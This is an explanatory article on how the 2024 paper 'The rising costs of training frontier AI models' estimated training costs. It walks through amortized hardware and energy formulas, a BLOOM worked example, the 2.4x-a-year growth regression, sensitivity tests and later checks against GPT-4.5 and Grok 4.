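# How "The rising costs of training frontier AI models" estimated training costs

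## What did the paper set out to measure, and from what data?

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), by Ben Cottier, Robi Rahman and colleagues, studies how much it costs to train the largest AI models and how fast that cost has grown. Its six authors come from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, and from the AI Index, a yearly report on the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). They found that the cost of training a frontier model has multiplied by about 2.4 every year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that pace, the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

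Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, while passing large amounts of data through it. Researchers measure the arithmetic this takes in FLOP, the number of individual operations. Thousands of accelerator chips share the work. Some are GPUs, sold mostly by NVIDIA, and others are TPUs, which Google makes for its own use and rents out. In this study, a frontier model is one that ranked in the top ten for training compute when it came out.

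Most of the paper's figures are for the final training run alone. This is the long computation, on a whole cluster of chips, that a developer starts after its staff have tried out ideas in smaller experiments, or "derisking runs". Epoch AI, in an analysis of OpenAI's spending, defines the final run as the one that produced the version the company released. Where the training time is known, the median in the study's data is about 33 days.

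Companies seldom publish the cost of a final training run, and they often withhold the facts an outsider would need to estimate it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), for example, contains no information on the model's size, hardware or training compute. OpenAI attributed the omission to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) includes his remark without any breakdown, so the figure is hard to compare with an estimate that covers only the final run.

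Disclosure has since got worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual scoring of AI developers, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, and that training compute was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and new companies that year. But *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, reports the same trend, with developers of several of the most resource-intensive systems no longer disclosing even how long training took.

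### Authors and funding

Cottier and Rahman led Epoch AI's research into training costs, according to a footnote in the 2024 AI Index. Loredana Fattorini, the third author, is an applied economist on the AI Index team. She took her doctorate at the IMT School for Advanced Studies in Lucca and did empirical research on industrial organization and international trade, according to her Stanford University staff profile. Nestor Maslej also works on the AI Index, while Tamay Besiroglu and David Owen wrote as members of Epoch AI. The paper has no statement of who did what, so people outside the team can't tell which author was responsible for which part of the method.

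The AI Index funded the study with a grant and employed some of its authors, but neither the AI Index nor Epoch AI sells chips or models. The estimates based on cloud rental prices first appeared in the AI Index's April 2024 report, a month before the paper. Outsiders can rerun the analysis using Epoch AI's public code repository, *training-cost-trends*, which contains the program and snapshots of the model, chip and price data.

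Epoch AI's earlier study, *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), used a simpler method. A single researcher combined compute estimates for 124 systems with the general trend in how much computing a dollar buys, and estimated that training costs grew by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of 3.2. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) instead used prices for particular chips and added the costs of the servers around them, the network between the servers, and electricity.

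### What GPT-4 cost

"Cost" can mean several things here, and for GPT-4 the answers differ by a factor of twenty.

The paper's main measure is the amortized cost of a training run, which is the value the hardware loses during the run plus the cost of energy. Cottier and colleagues don't count the hardware's full purchase price because a company that buys a cluster trains one model on it for some weeks or months and then uses it for something else. For GPT-4, the amortized cost comes to about $40 million. This measure suits the economics of the business, where a developer spreads the cost of its hardware over years of training and serving models.

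A quicker method is to estimate what training would have cost on rented chips by multiplying the number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) by the hourly price. The AI Index used this method to put GPT-4 at about $78 million, adjusted for inflation. Rental estimates are about twice as high as amortized ones on average, and Cottier and colleagues expect them to be too high for frontier models, because the developers mostly own their hardware or have private deals with a cloud provider. The gap is much wider for Google's Gemini Ultra, which the AI Index put at $191 million, against an amortized cost of about $30 million. Google makes its own TPUs and so avoids the markup on GPUs. The chips had also been announced about two years before training began, and the amortized estimate assumes they had lost more than half their value by then. Rental prices are still useful for checking the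 trend and for estimating the cost of some models with too little data on hardware purchases.

Buying all the chips, servers and networking equipment that OpenAI used for GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million, twenty times the amortized figure. This acquisition cost matters for judging who can afford to compete and how much money is at risk if a model does worse than expected. A developer can avoid it by renting, but then depends on a cloud company that has already bought the hardware.

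These estimates all leave out the cost of staff and of experiments before the final training run. For four models, GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3), the authors also estimated the development cost, which includes both. This took more time and required a list of each model's contributors. They call it the most comprehensive of their approaches, but want better evidence on how companies develop models before recommending it as the default.

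### From 796 models to 41

The data came from Epoch AI's database of notable machine learning models, which had 796 entries at the time. A model qualifies if it advanced the state of the art on a recognized benchmark, received at least 1,000 citations, had at least a million monthly users, or had comparable historical importance. Size is not a criterion, and many of the models are small.

The authors first kept the models that had an estimate of training compute and were published between 1 October 2015 and 31 December 2023. Earlier research had identified the starting date as the beginning of the large-scale era in machine learning. That left 276 models. For each one, the authors consulted the original publication and recorded, where possible, the type and number of chips, the training time and the utilization, meaning the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieved.

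From the 276 they took the models that ranked in the top ten by training compute on the day of release, which gave 41 frontier models. The ranking moves with time. A system from 2017 competes only with what existed in 2017, and so the sample contains runs that cost well under a million dollars as well as GPT-4. The authors considered other rules, such as taking a top percentage of models or those furthest above the compute trend. Their objection was that such rules depend on which smaller models happen to be in the database, whereas a top-ten list changes only if a frontier model is missing. (Anyone who repeats the exercise with the current database should know that Epoch AI now reserves its "frontier" label for the top five.)

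Prices came from a second dataset, which the team compiled itself. It has 142 entries for 24 types of chip between 2015 and 2023, of which 52 are purchase prices and 90 are cloud rental prices. The purchase prices average little more than two per chip type, which is thin coverage for a period in which AI hardware changed several times. There are none for TPUs, since Google has never sold them, so the authors had to estimate what the chips cost Google to produce. This affects a large part of the sample, as leaving out the models trained on TPUs reduced the main regression in the paper's first version from 45 models to 23.

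### Finding the chip-hours

The amortized cost and the cloud cost of a training run are both proportional to its chip-hours, so an error in the chip-hours produces the same percentage error in either cost. Few developers report chip-hours directly, but there are two ways to work them out, each using different information.

If a developer discloses how many chips it used and for how long, multiplying the two gives the chip-hours, without any assumption about how well the chips performed. In an example from *Estimation*, the guide to Epoch AI's database, 128 TPUs run for two days, which is 256 chip-days, or 6,144 chip-hours.

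Otherwise the researchers can work back from the training compute:

chip-hours = training compute in FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilization × 3,600)

For an ordinary language model, the training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (word fragments in the training data). The chip's documentation lists its peak speed. Utilization, the share of that speed achieved in training, is harder to determine because chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or the network. Epoch AI estimates that utilization is typically 30% to 50% for large runs, and when a developer doesn't report it, Epoch AI uses a value from comparable models of the same period.

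Meta reported that training Llama 2 70B took 1,720,320 hours on NVIDIA A100 chips, which makes it possible to check the formula. The model has 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. An A100 has a peak of about 312 trillion operations per second, so at 40% utilization the formula gives 1.87 million chip-hours, 9% above the published number. If the utilization were unknown, the typical range would give estimates from 1.5 to 2.5 million chip-hours.

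The precision of the arithmetic can matter more than that. Chips run much faster on lower-precision numbers, so if a developer doesn't name the number format it used, the chip's peak speed is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that for MedBERT, a small medical model, this uncertainty alone could change the compute figure by a factor of four.

GPT-4 is a harder case than any of these because OpenAI disclosed neither the chips nor the compute. Epoch AI based its estimate on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. It labels the estimate "Speculative" in its database, meaning the value could plausibly be 31 times too high or too low. The $40 million and $800 million figures depend on the same kind of reporting, so they are less reliable than a figure for Llama 2 would be.

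Developers usually disclose only some of the details of how they trained a model. By late 2026 the database had grown to 3,731 models, and Epoch AI had a chip count for 23% of them, a training time for 15% and a utilization figure for 2%. It gives a training cost for only 225, still calculated by the paper's amortized method.

### The two versions

The paper exists in two versions, and the differences are a common source of confusion.

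| | May 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 5 | 6, with Besiroglu |
| Frontier models | 45 | 41 |
| Growth in amortized cost | 2.4× a year | 2.4× a year |
| Interval around it | 2.0 to 3.1 (95%) | 2.0 to 2.9 (90%) |
| Growth in power needed for training | 2.0× a year | 2.2× a year |
| First one-gigawatt run, if the trend holds | by 2029 | 2028 |

The sample shrank because the authors excluded fine-tuned versions of models already on the list. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training on a finished model. Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in the total for any model built on it, so a lightly adjusted copy of a very large model would also rank as very large. The same expensive training run could then appear in the data twice and push a separate model out of the top ten.

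The newer version's interval is narrower almost entirely because it uses 90% confidence instead of 95%. At 90%, the older interval would also run from about 2.0 to 2.9. Dropping the fine-tuned models made the dataset cleaner but did not change the main result.

The February 2025 version is the one to cite, but many pages still quote the earlier one. Epoch AI's own summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024) by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, still had the 45 models and the 95% interval in November 2026. The chart in Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2024) used data from June 2024 and listed five authors when the site archived it in September 2025. The chart also converts costs to 2023 dollars using US consumer prices, so its values for single models may not match the paper's.

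## How is the cost of one training run calculated?

Besides the chip-hours of a run, the calculation requires the cost of one chip for one hour. Cottier and colleagues calculate this from hardware and electricity prices for the amortized cost, and take it from cloud companies' price lists for the cloud cost.

### From one chip to a cluster

A training cluster contains a lot besides accelerator chips. GPUs usually sit eight to a server, alongside ordinary processors, memory and the switches that connect the eight to each other. Further switches and cables join the servers together. The authors spread the cost of all this equipment over the chips:

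acquisition cost per chip = chip price × 1.64 × 1.23

The factor of 1.64 covers the rest of the server, including the seller's markup. "The rising costs of training frontier AI models" derives it by comparing the price of NVIDIA's DGX servers with the price of eight separate GPUs. This was possible for only three chips, the P100 (1.54), the V100 (1.69) and the A100 (1.66). Those three keep their own factors, and every other chip gets the average. For the A100, NVIDIA's *Training, Inference, Data Analytics Unified on One Platform* (2020), the press release for the DGX A100, gives a starting price of $199,000, and eight GPUs at the paper's price of $15,000 each cost $120,000, a ratio of 1.66. Where a server price was already available, the paper divides it by the number of GPUs instead of using the factor.

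DGX servers are not ideal for this purpose because builders of large clusters tend to prefer NVIDIA's more customizable HGX line, but the authors found very little about HGX pricing. They also cite an outside cost breakdown of a newer server, the DGX H100, that implies a factor of about 1.4, so 1.64 may be somewhat high for recent hardware.

The factor of 1.23 accounts for the network between servers. It comes from a then-unpublished estimate that networking makes up about 19% of a cluster's total cost, based on NVIDIA's reference design for H100 clusters. The servers make up the other 81%, and 1 ÷ 0.81 is about 1.23. In clusters of 4,096 GPUs or more, networking's share rises to 20% because they need a third layer of switches. Another hardware expert gave a range of 10% to 20% for A100 clusters.

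For an A100, the calculation is $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23, or about $30,600. A chip in a working cluster therefore costs about twice as much as the chip alone. The estimate excludes interest on any loan to buy the hardware.

### How fast the hardware loses value

A cluster is rarely new when a training run begins, so "The rising costs of training frontier AI models" estimates its remaining value from the rate at which chips improve. If this year's GPUs do more computing per dollar than last year's, the older ones are worth less than their original price.

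value at start of training = acquisition cost ÷ exp(r × ln 10 × years since the chip became available)

Here r is the depreciation rate in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, and multiplying by ln 10 converts it for use in an exponential. "The rising costs of training frontier AI models" sets r at 0.14, based on an earlier Epoch AI study of GPU price-performance. At that rate, a dollar buys 38% more computing each year, and hardware keeps 72% of its value after one year, 52% after two and 20% after five.

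The age of the hardware depends on when it was acquired and when training began, and neither date is usually public. "The rising costs of training frontier AI models" counts a GPU's age from 90 days after the chip goes on the market, to allow for delivery, and a TPU's age from the day Google announced the chip. If the start of training is unknown, the paper estimates it by taking the model's publication date and subtracting the training time, plus 60 days for evaluating the model and writing it up. Reasonable changes to these dates make little difference.

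The value chosen for r may be too low or too high. It describes progress in 32-bit arithmetic, but AI developers have moved to lower-precision number formats, in which chips have improved faster. Counting those gains would make old hardware lose value sooner. But when Epoch AI launched its hardware database, it reported that leading AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, hardware would keep 77% of its value after a year instead of 72%.

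Chips also break, but "The rising costs of training frontier AI models" leaves this out of its estimates. To justify this, it cites the training of BLOOM, an open language model, on 384 A100 GPUs, one or two of which failed each week. Even if every failure had destroyed a chip, the average chip would have lasted 3.7 years. NVIDIA's warranty also covers defects.

### The part that one run uses up

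The exact formula for the value lost during a run is:

amortized hardware cost = value at start × number of chips × (1 − exp(−r × ln 10 × training time in years))

This requires the number of chips and the training time separately, and often the authors could estimate only the product of the two. They therefore used a shortcut that needs only chip-hours:

amortized hardware cost ≈ value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × r × ln 10

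There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the middle term is the number of chip-years. The last two terms multiply to 0.32. The shortcut assumes that hardware keeps losing value at its initial rate, although it actually loses a little less each month than the month before. Over a full year, the shortcut gives a loss of 32% and the exact formula gives 28%. Over 33 days, the median training time in the data, both give 2.9%. Since nearly all the runs in the study are much shorter than a year, the error is small compared with the uncertainty about prices and chip-hours.

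Both formulas count only the hours of a model's final training run. A cluster also loses value while it sits idle between projects, but no model's estimate includes that loss. In this respect, the estimates reflect the costs of a developer that keeps its chips in use all year.

### Electricity

The energy cost is a product of five numbers:

energy cost = electricity price × rated power × average load × data center overhead × chip-hours

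Rated power is the maximum the hardware should draw. "The rising costs of training frontier AI models" scales it up from the chip to include the chip's share of the server. Because real consumption is lower, the paper uses an average load of 75% for GPUs, based on several published sources, and 43% for TPUs, as measurements of power use suggested.

The overhead is for cooling and losses in distributing power within the building. "The rising costs of training frontier AI models" multiplies by 1.1 for very large operators such as Alphabet and Microsoft, which run efficient data centers, and by 1.25 for all others. The electricity price is the average for industrial customers in the year the model came out.

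### BLOOM, step by step

BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, was trained in 2022 on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. Cottier and colleagues list 1,161,261 A100-hours for the training run and the resulting cost, but not the steps in between. The table below reconstructs those steps using their A100 price and factors.

"The rising costs of training frontier AI models" assumes that BLOOM's training started on 11 March 2022, the date given in Hugging Face's announcement, *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model*. The hardware was then 1.58 years old, counted from 90 days after the A100 went on the market on 14 May 2020. An eight-GPU server draws at most 6.5 kW, according to NVIDIA's documentation. The electricity price is the US industrial average of 8.32 cents per kWh, from a table published by the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy.

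| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost per chip | $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 | $30,600 |
| Value per chip at start | $30,600 ÷ exp(0.322 × 1.58) | $18,400 |
| Chip-years | 1,161,261 ÷ 8,760 | 132.6 |
| **Hardware cost** | $18,400 × 132.6 × 0.322 | **$0.79 million** |
| Power per chip, with overhead | 6.5 kW ÷ 8 × 75% × 1.25 | 0.762 kW |
| Electricity used | 0.762 kW × 1,161,261 hours | 885 MWh |
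| **Energy cost** | 885,000 kWh × $0.0832 | **$0.07 million** |
| **Total** | | **$0.86 million** |

The paper gives BLOOM's amortized cost as $0.8 million in one sentence and $900,000 in another, and the reconstruction falls between the two. The reconstruction can't be exact, partly because it uses the $15,000 price of an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, while BLOOM's chips had 80. The start date matters less, since moving it by a month changes the hardware cost by under 3%. Using the same factors, buying the 384 chips with their servers and network would have cost about $11.8 million, fifteen times the hardware cost of the run.

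Cottier and colleagues' chip-hour figure for BLOOM looks slightly too high. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) gives the model's computing budget as 1,161,216 A100-hours, or 384 chips for 18 weeks. Their figure is the same number with the last two digits swapped, so it is probably the budget rather than the time used. The model's main paper, *BLOOM* (2022), reports 1,082,990 hours, which agrees with the 117 days of training in Hugging Face's announcement. Using this lower figure reduces the reconstructed total to $0.80 million.

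The electricity estimate is also about twice the 433 MWh that the BLOOM researchers reported. Their figure works out to 400 watts per chip, the rated power of an A100 alone, so it seems to exclude the rest of the server and the cooling. Halving the electricity estimate would reduce BLOOM's total cost by only about 4%.

### What does a TPU cost Google?

The first formula requires a chip price, but Google's TPUs have none, so the paper makes a low and a high estimate of what each generation cost Google. The estimates for TPU v4, which dates from 2021, illustrate the method.

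The low estimate for a TPU v4 is its manufacturing cost. "The rising costs of training frontier AI models" starts from an estimate that NVIDIA spends $8,665 per GPU to make a complete H100 system. It multiplies this by 0.28, because a TPU v4 has 28% of the H100's performance, and by 1.48, because the TPU is the older chip and a given amount of performance cost more to produce at the time. This gives about $3,570 per chip for a TPU server, and removing the other server parts leaves $2,203 for the TPU itself. Google's true cost should be higher, because the estimate doesn't account for research and development, the smaller production volume of TPUs, or the expense of designing them jointly with the chip company Broadcom.

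For its high estimate of the cost of a TPU v4, "The rising costs of training frontier AI models" used the price the chip might sell for if Google put it on the market. Scaling from the prices of comparable NVIDIA GPUs gave $12,119. This is probably too high, because GPU prices include NVIDIA's markup, which Google doesn't pay on its own chips.

The two estimates differ by a factor of 5.5. "The rising costs of training frontier AI models" uses their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is about $5,200. This is 2.3 times the low estimate, and the high estimate is 2.3 times this. An ordinary average would have been about $7,200, which is proportionally much closer to the high estimate. The geometric mean is a sensible compromise when estimates could be off by a multiple, but no direct evidence shows that the true value lies in the middle. The results for the three earlier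 generations were between $5,000 and $5,500.

The remaining steps are the same for TPUs as for GPUs. Multiplying by 1.64 and 1.23 brings the estimated cost of a TPU v4 in a cluster to about $10,400, a third of the figure for an A100. Both factors come from NVIDIA equipment, and the authors say they have "substantial uncertainty" about whether the networking factor fits Google's.

### Renting the same chips

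The cloud cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an hourly rental price, which already includes energy and networking. To set the price, "The rising costs of training frontier AI models" first identified the cloud company that the developer most likely used, choosing Google Cloud for Google's labs and Microsoft Azure for OpenAI. It then estimated when the developer obtained the hardware by subtracting the training time and two months from the publication date. Finally, it looked for the price closest to that date for that chip and company.

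Cloud companies charge less per hour for a chip when the customer commits to a longer rental. "The rising costs of training frontier AI models" uses the rate for a three-year commitment, even though a training run lasts weeks or months. Its authors asked several providers for quotes and found that a large customer can negotiate a price well below the public one. On average, the three-year rate was the closest to what they thought a developer would be offered, whatever the length of its contract.

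Often the database had no price for the exact chip, company and date. According to the appendix to Stanford HAI's 2024 report, which used the same approach, the researchers then looked for a price for the same chip and company on another date or, failing that, for the same chip at another company. If a company had published only shorter-term rates, they estimated the three-year rate from its usual discount.

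For BLOOM, Cottier and colleagues estimate a cloud cost of $1.99 million. This implies $1.71 per chip-hour, against about 74 cents in the reconstruction above. The ratio of 2.3 is close to the average. A cloud company's prices have to cover the wear on its chips, electricity, buildings, staff and the hours it fails to rent out, plus a profit. A developer with its own data centers has some of these expenses too, but the preferred method, amortized cost, leaves them out. They therefore explain part of the gap, along with the cloud company's profit.

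### Why Gemini Ultra looks so cheap

The formulas also account for the much wider gap between the two estimates for Gemini Ultra, $191 million and $30 million. By the amortized method, Gemini Ultra cost less to train than GPT-4, although its training took more compute.

Its TPUs were cheap and no longer new. A TPU v4 at half its original value costs about 19 cents an hour in depreciation, compared with 68 cents for an A100 in the BLOOM example.

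The two numbers differ because they measure different costs. An outside company renting TPUs at the three-year rate would have paid about $191 million for the run. The $30 million is an estimate of how much of the value of Google's existing hardware the run used up. This estimate is less reliable because it depends on a chip price that also had to be estimated.

### Where the money goes

Averaged over the frontier models, the amortized cost of a final training run divides up as follows:

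| Component | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Accelerator chips | 44% |
| Other server parts, including markup | 29% |
| Networking between servers | 17% |
| Energy | 9% |

The first three shares are mostly the assumed factors in another form. Hardware is 91% of the total, and 19% of that is 17%, the networking share. Dividing what is left by 1.64 gives 45% for the chips, almost exactly the number in the table. The breakdown is thus no independent evidence about how developers divide their hardware budgets. (The abstract has a lower range for energy, 2% to 6%, because there the authors divide by the cost of developing the whole model, staff included.)

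Energy's share of the cost varies between models, depending on the type of chip, the electricity price and the age of the hardware. In the BLOOM reconstruction it is about 9%. With new A100s it would have been closer to 5%, because the chips would have lost more value per hour while the electricity cost the same.

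## How did the authors get 2.4 times a year, and has it held?

The growth rate comes from a straight line that Cottier and colleagues fitted through their 41 cost estimates by regression, the standard method for finding the line closest to a set of points:

log₁₀(cost) = a + b × publication date in years

On a logarithmic scale, a cost that multiplies by the same factor every year rises in a straight line. The line's slope, b, is the growth in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. Cottier and colleagues found a slope of 0.38, so costs grew by a factor of 10^0.38, or 2.4, each year. At that rate, costs double in a little over nine months. The 90% interval for the slope is 0.29 to 0.47 OOM per year, or growth of 2.0 to 2.9 times a year.

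The fit has an R² of 0.58, so a model's publication date accounts for 58% of the variation in log cost. The remaining variation is large enough that a growth rate calculated from two models depends heavily on which two are chosen. In Epoch AI's online cost table, GPT-3 cost about $2 million in 2020 and GPT-4 cost $40 million in 2023, a rise of 2.9 times a year. Google's PaLM cost $3 million in 2022 and PaLM 2 cost $5 million a year later, a rise of only about 1.6 times.

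The authors ran the same regression on other measures of cost:

| Measure | Growth per year | 90% interval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy | 2.4× | 2.0 to 2.9 | 41 |
| The same, without models trained on TPUs | 3.0× | 2.4 to 3.7 | 22 |
| Cloud rental | 2.5× | 2.1 to 3.1 | 36 |
| Hardware acquisition | 2.5× | 2.1 to 3.0 | 40 |

(The paper's text gives 2.9× for the version without TPUs. The slope of 0.47 OOM works out to 2.95, so the difference is presumably rounding.)

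The growth rates for amortized cost and cloud cost don't differ significantly, which is good evidence that the method of pricing a chip-hour has little effect on the trend. The comparison doesn't test the chip-hour figures, because both methods use the same ones.

The estimated growth in acquisition cost is higher than the 2.4 figure implies. Amortized cost depends on the value of the cluster and the length of the run, and training times have grown by about 1.2 times a year. Dividing 2.4 by 1.2 suggests that cluster costs should have doubled each year, but the regression gives 2.5 times. Cottier and colleagues attribute the gap to the two analyses covering different models. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, puts growth in the up-front cost of AI clusters at 1.9 times a year, which is closer to 2 than to 2.5.

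### Which errors affect the slope?

If developers paid twice as much for hardware as the paper assumes, every hardware cost would double, which adds 0.30 to its base-10 logarithm. The trend line would move up but keep the same slope, so the growth rate can be sound even if the dollar figures for individual models are far off.

An error that changes over time alters the slope. If the estimates were accurate in 2016 but only half the true cost in 2023, the true slope would be steeper by log₁₀(2) ÷ 7, or about 0.04 orders of magnitude a year. Growth would then be about 2.65 times a year instead of 2.4.

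TPUs could be causing an error of this kind. The paper's estimate of what a TPU cost Google stays between about $5,000 and $5,500 for all four generations from 2015 to 2021, while the NVIDIA chips it uses for comparison rose from $5,699 for the P100 to $15,000 for the A100. Perhaps TPUs did stay that cheap. But if Google's true cost rose from near the paper's low estimate for the first generation, about $2,700, to near its high estimate for the fourth, about $12,100, the regression did not capture the increase.

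Without the TPU models, growth rises to about 3.0 times a year, a statistically significant difference, and the line fits better, with an R² of 0.77. The 3.0 is best read as the growth rate for developers that use GPUs, not as a corrected value, because dropping the TPU models removes 19 of the 41 models and Google's costs may really have been unusual. In Epoch AI's table, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is among the most expensive systems of 2017, at $600,000. In 2023, Google's PaLM 2 took nearly twice the compute of Falcon-180B, a model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, at half the cost. High early costs and low later ones both flatten the trend. If Google does train models more cheaply than its competitors, its low costs belong in the average.

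### The sensitivity tests

Cottier and colleagues also changed their other assumptions one at a time:

| Change | Effect on growth | Average effect on costs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10 | Similar rate | Not stated |
| The 20% of models furthest above the compute trend | Slower growth | Not stated |
| Depreciation rate r of 0.10 instead of 0.14 | No significant change | −15% |
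| r of 0.18 | No significant change | +10% |
| r of 0.30 | No significant change | +30% |
| No delivery delay, training starts 15 days later | None | −4% |
| Delivery takes 180 days, training starts 60 days earlier | None | +10% |

The values 0.10 and 0.18 are the ends of the 90% interval for progress in GPU price-performance. The authors chose 0.30 as an extreme case, based on a claim that single-GPU speed at running models had improved a thousandfold in a decade.

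Even this extreme case has a modest effect, because a higher depreciation rate lowers the hardware's value when training begins but makes it lose value faster during the run. For two-year-old chips, raising r from 0.14 to 0.18 reduces the starting value from 52% of the purchase price to 44% and increases the rate of loss from 32% a year to 41%. The hardware cost of a run therefore rises by only about 7%.

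The tests of r and of the dates are also rather easy to pass, because they move most of the costs in the same direction by similar proportions, and changing every cost by the same proportion wouldn't affect the slope. The choice of models is a harder test, and one alternative produced a flatter line. It selected models by their distance above the compute trend, which set a high threshold for the early years and left out many of the cheaper early models. The authors considered the flatter line an artifact of this rule.

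### What changed from the 2023 study

Cottier's simpler 2023 study for Epoch AI used the general trend in computing per dollar. It also assumed that every developer used 35% of its chips' peak speed and replaced them after two years. Because these two values were the same for every system, they affected the estimated costs but not their growth rate.

Epoch AI's study found growth of 3.2 times a year across notable systems of every size published between 2009 and 2022. For the 25 large-scale systems since late 2015, the rate was only 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or 1.6 times, with a 90% interval of 0.1 to 0.4 OOM. The 2024 paper is also about the largest models, so its estimate of 2.4 times a year is more fairly compared with 1.6, and is a large upward revision.

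Several changes probably contributed. The 2023 study selected large-scale systems that were far above the general compute trend, a rule similar to the one that lowered the growth estimate in the later sensitivity test. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were such outliers that they made later systems look less exceptional. The data also stopped in mid-2022, before GPT-4, and the most expensive system was Google's Minerva, at $3.27 million. For the 2024 paper, the authors ranked models against others of their own time, extended the data to the end of 2023 and used prices for the chips the models were actually trained on, including TPUs.

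The older trend for large systems has proved a poor predictor. Extended to the start of 2030, it gave a training cost of $80 million, with a range of $6 million to $700 million. But Cottier didn't rely on it alone. The study's best-guess forecast started from a cost of $380 million in 2025, which was close to later estimates for that year.

### A billion dollars by 2027

To project the cost of the largest run, the 2024 paper starts from GPT-4 and applies the growth rate. From March 2023 to the start of 2027 is 3.8 years:

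$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

On this path the cost passes a billion dollars in November 2026. That date is sensitive to the growth rate, as the table below shows. The last row uses a rate that Epoch AI published in November 2026.

| Growth per year | July 2025 | Start of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0× (low end of the interval) | $200 million | $560 million |
| 2.4× | $300 million | $1.1 billion |
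| 2.9× (high end) | $470 million | $2.3 billion |
| 3.5× | $730 million | $4.7 billion |

The projected date for billion-dollar training runs also depends on the starting point, GPT-4's cost. That estimate could be several times too high or too low, and an error of a factor of two would shift the date by about nine months.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected a billion-dollar training run much sooner than the paper's trend implies. In an April 2024 interview that the paper cites, he said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion within the next two years. The trend gives about $190 million for the end of 2024.

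One test of the trend is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained between May and September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives about $390 million. This is a cloud cost, so it should be compared with the cloud trend, which would take GPT-4's $78 million to about $470 million by February 2025, when GPT-4.5 was released. The estimate is a little below the trend and less than half of Amodei's figure. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $500 million in total. Another developer may have spent more on a single run, but no public estimate shows this.

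### Grok 4, and the runs since

The most expensive model in Epoch AI's cost table is Grok 4, at $500 million. xAI released it in July 2025. Extending the 2.4× annual trend from GPT-4 gives about $300 million for that month, so Grok 4 cost roughly 1.6 times as much as the trend implied.

Epoch AI's detailed estimate for Grok 4 is $490 million, based on 246 million H100-hours. It got the same figure by applying a rental price of around $2 an hour and by adding up depreciation and electricity. For GPT-4, the rental method had given about twice as much as the amortized one. The agreement for Grok 4 supports the price used for an H100-hour, but both calculations use the same number of hours, so an error in that number would affect both results. Epoch AI derived the number from its knowledge of Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up, relying largely on vague public statements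 by the company.

How well the trend seems to have held also depends on when you check. In July 2024, a year before Grok 4, the most expensive model in the table was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at $50 million, when the trend implied about $130 million. Anyone checking then would have concluded that growth had slowed. The record then rose tenfold in twelve months. GPT-4.5, which the table doesn't include, would fill part of that gap.

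Grok 4 is also the table's last entry. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database, and in July 2026 that was still Grok 4, at roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. An undated Epoch AI research summary describes Grok 4 as the largest known training run by compute, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

There is still no credible public estimate of a billion-dollar final run, a few weeks before the date in the paper's forecast. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because developers now disclose so little about training. But costs don't have to rise with every release. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI. It expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once the company had learned how to scale up post-training, the further training that follows a model's main run.

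### 2.4 or 3.5 times a year?

Epoch AI's pages now give different growth rates for training costs. Cottier and Rahman's *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months for the largest AI models* (2024) still gives 2.4 times a year in its text, although the doubling time in its title equals 2.8 times a year. *AI in 2030* gives 2.5, with a forecast that growth of two to three times a year will continue until 2030. The *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, gives 3.5.

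The dashboard gives no method, period or set of models for its figure of 3.5 times a year. The figure appears just after the growth in training compute for frontier language models, which is five times a year since 2020, so it may cover the same models and years. Epoch AI may also have calculated it by dividing that fivefold growth by the yearly improvement in computing per dollar. The dashboard puts that improvement at 1.49 times a year since 2023, which gives 3.4. The paper's depreciation rate, equivalent to 1.38, gives 3.6. Both results are close to 3.5, but Epoch AI doesn't confirm that it derived the figure this way.

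Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, had used this shortcut about eight weeks before the paper came out. Sevilla told Fortune (2024) that costs were roughly tripling each year because compute was growing fourfold and efficiency 1.3-fold.

Faster cost growth for language models since 2020 would not contradict the paper, whose sample begins in late 2015 and includes every kind of AI. Some early game-playing systems were very expensive. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, cost $4 million in 2019 by Epoch AI's estimate, twice as much as GPT-3 cost the following year. Counting only language models since 2020 leaves out those expensive early systems, which makes the trend steeper.

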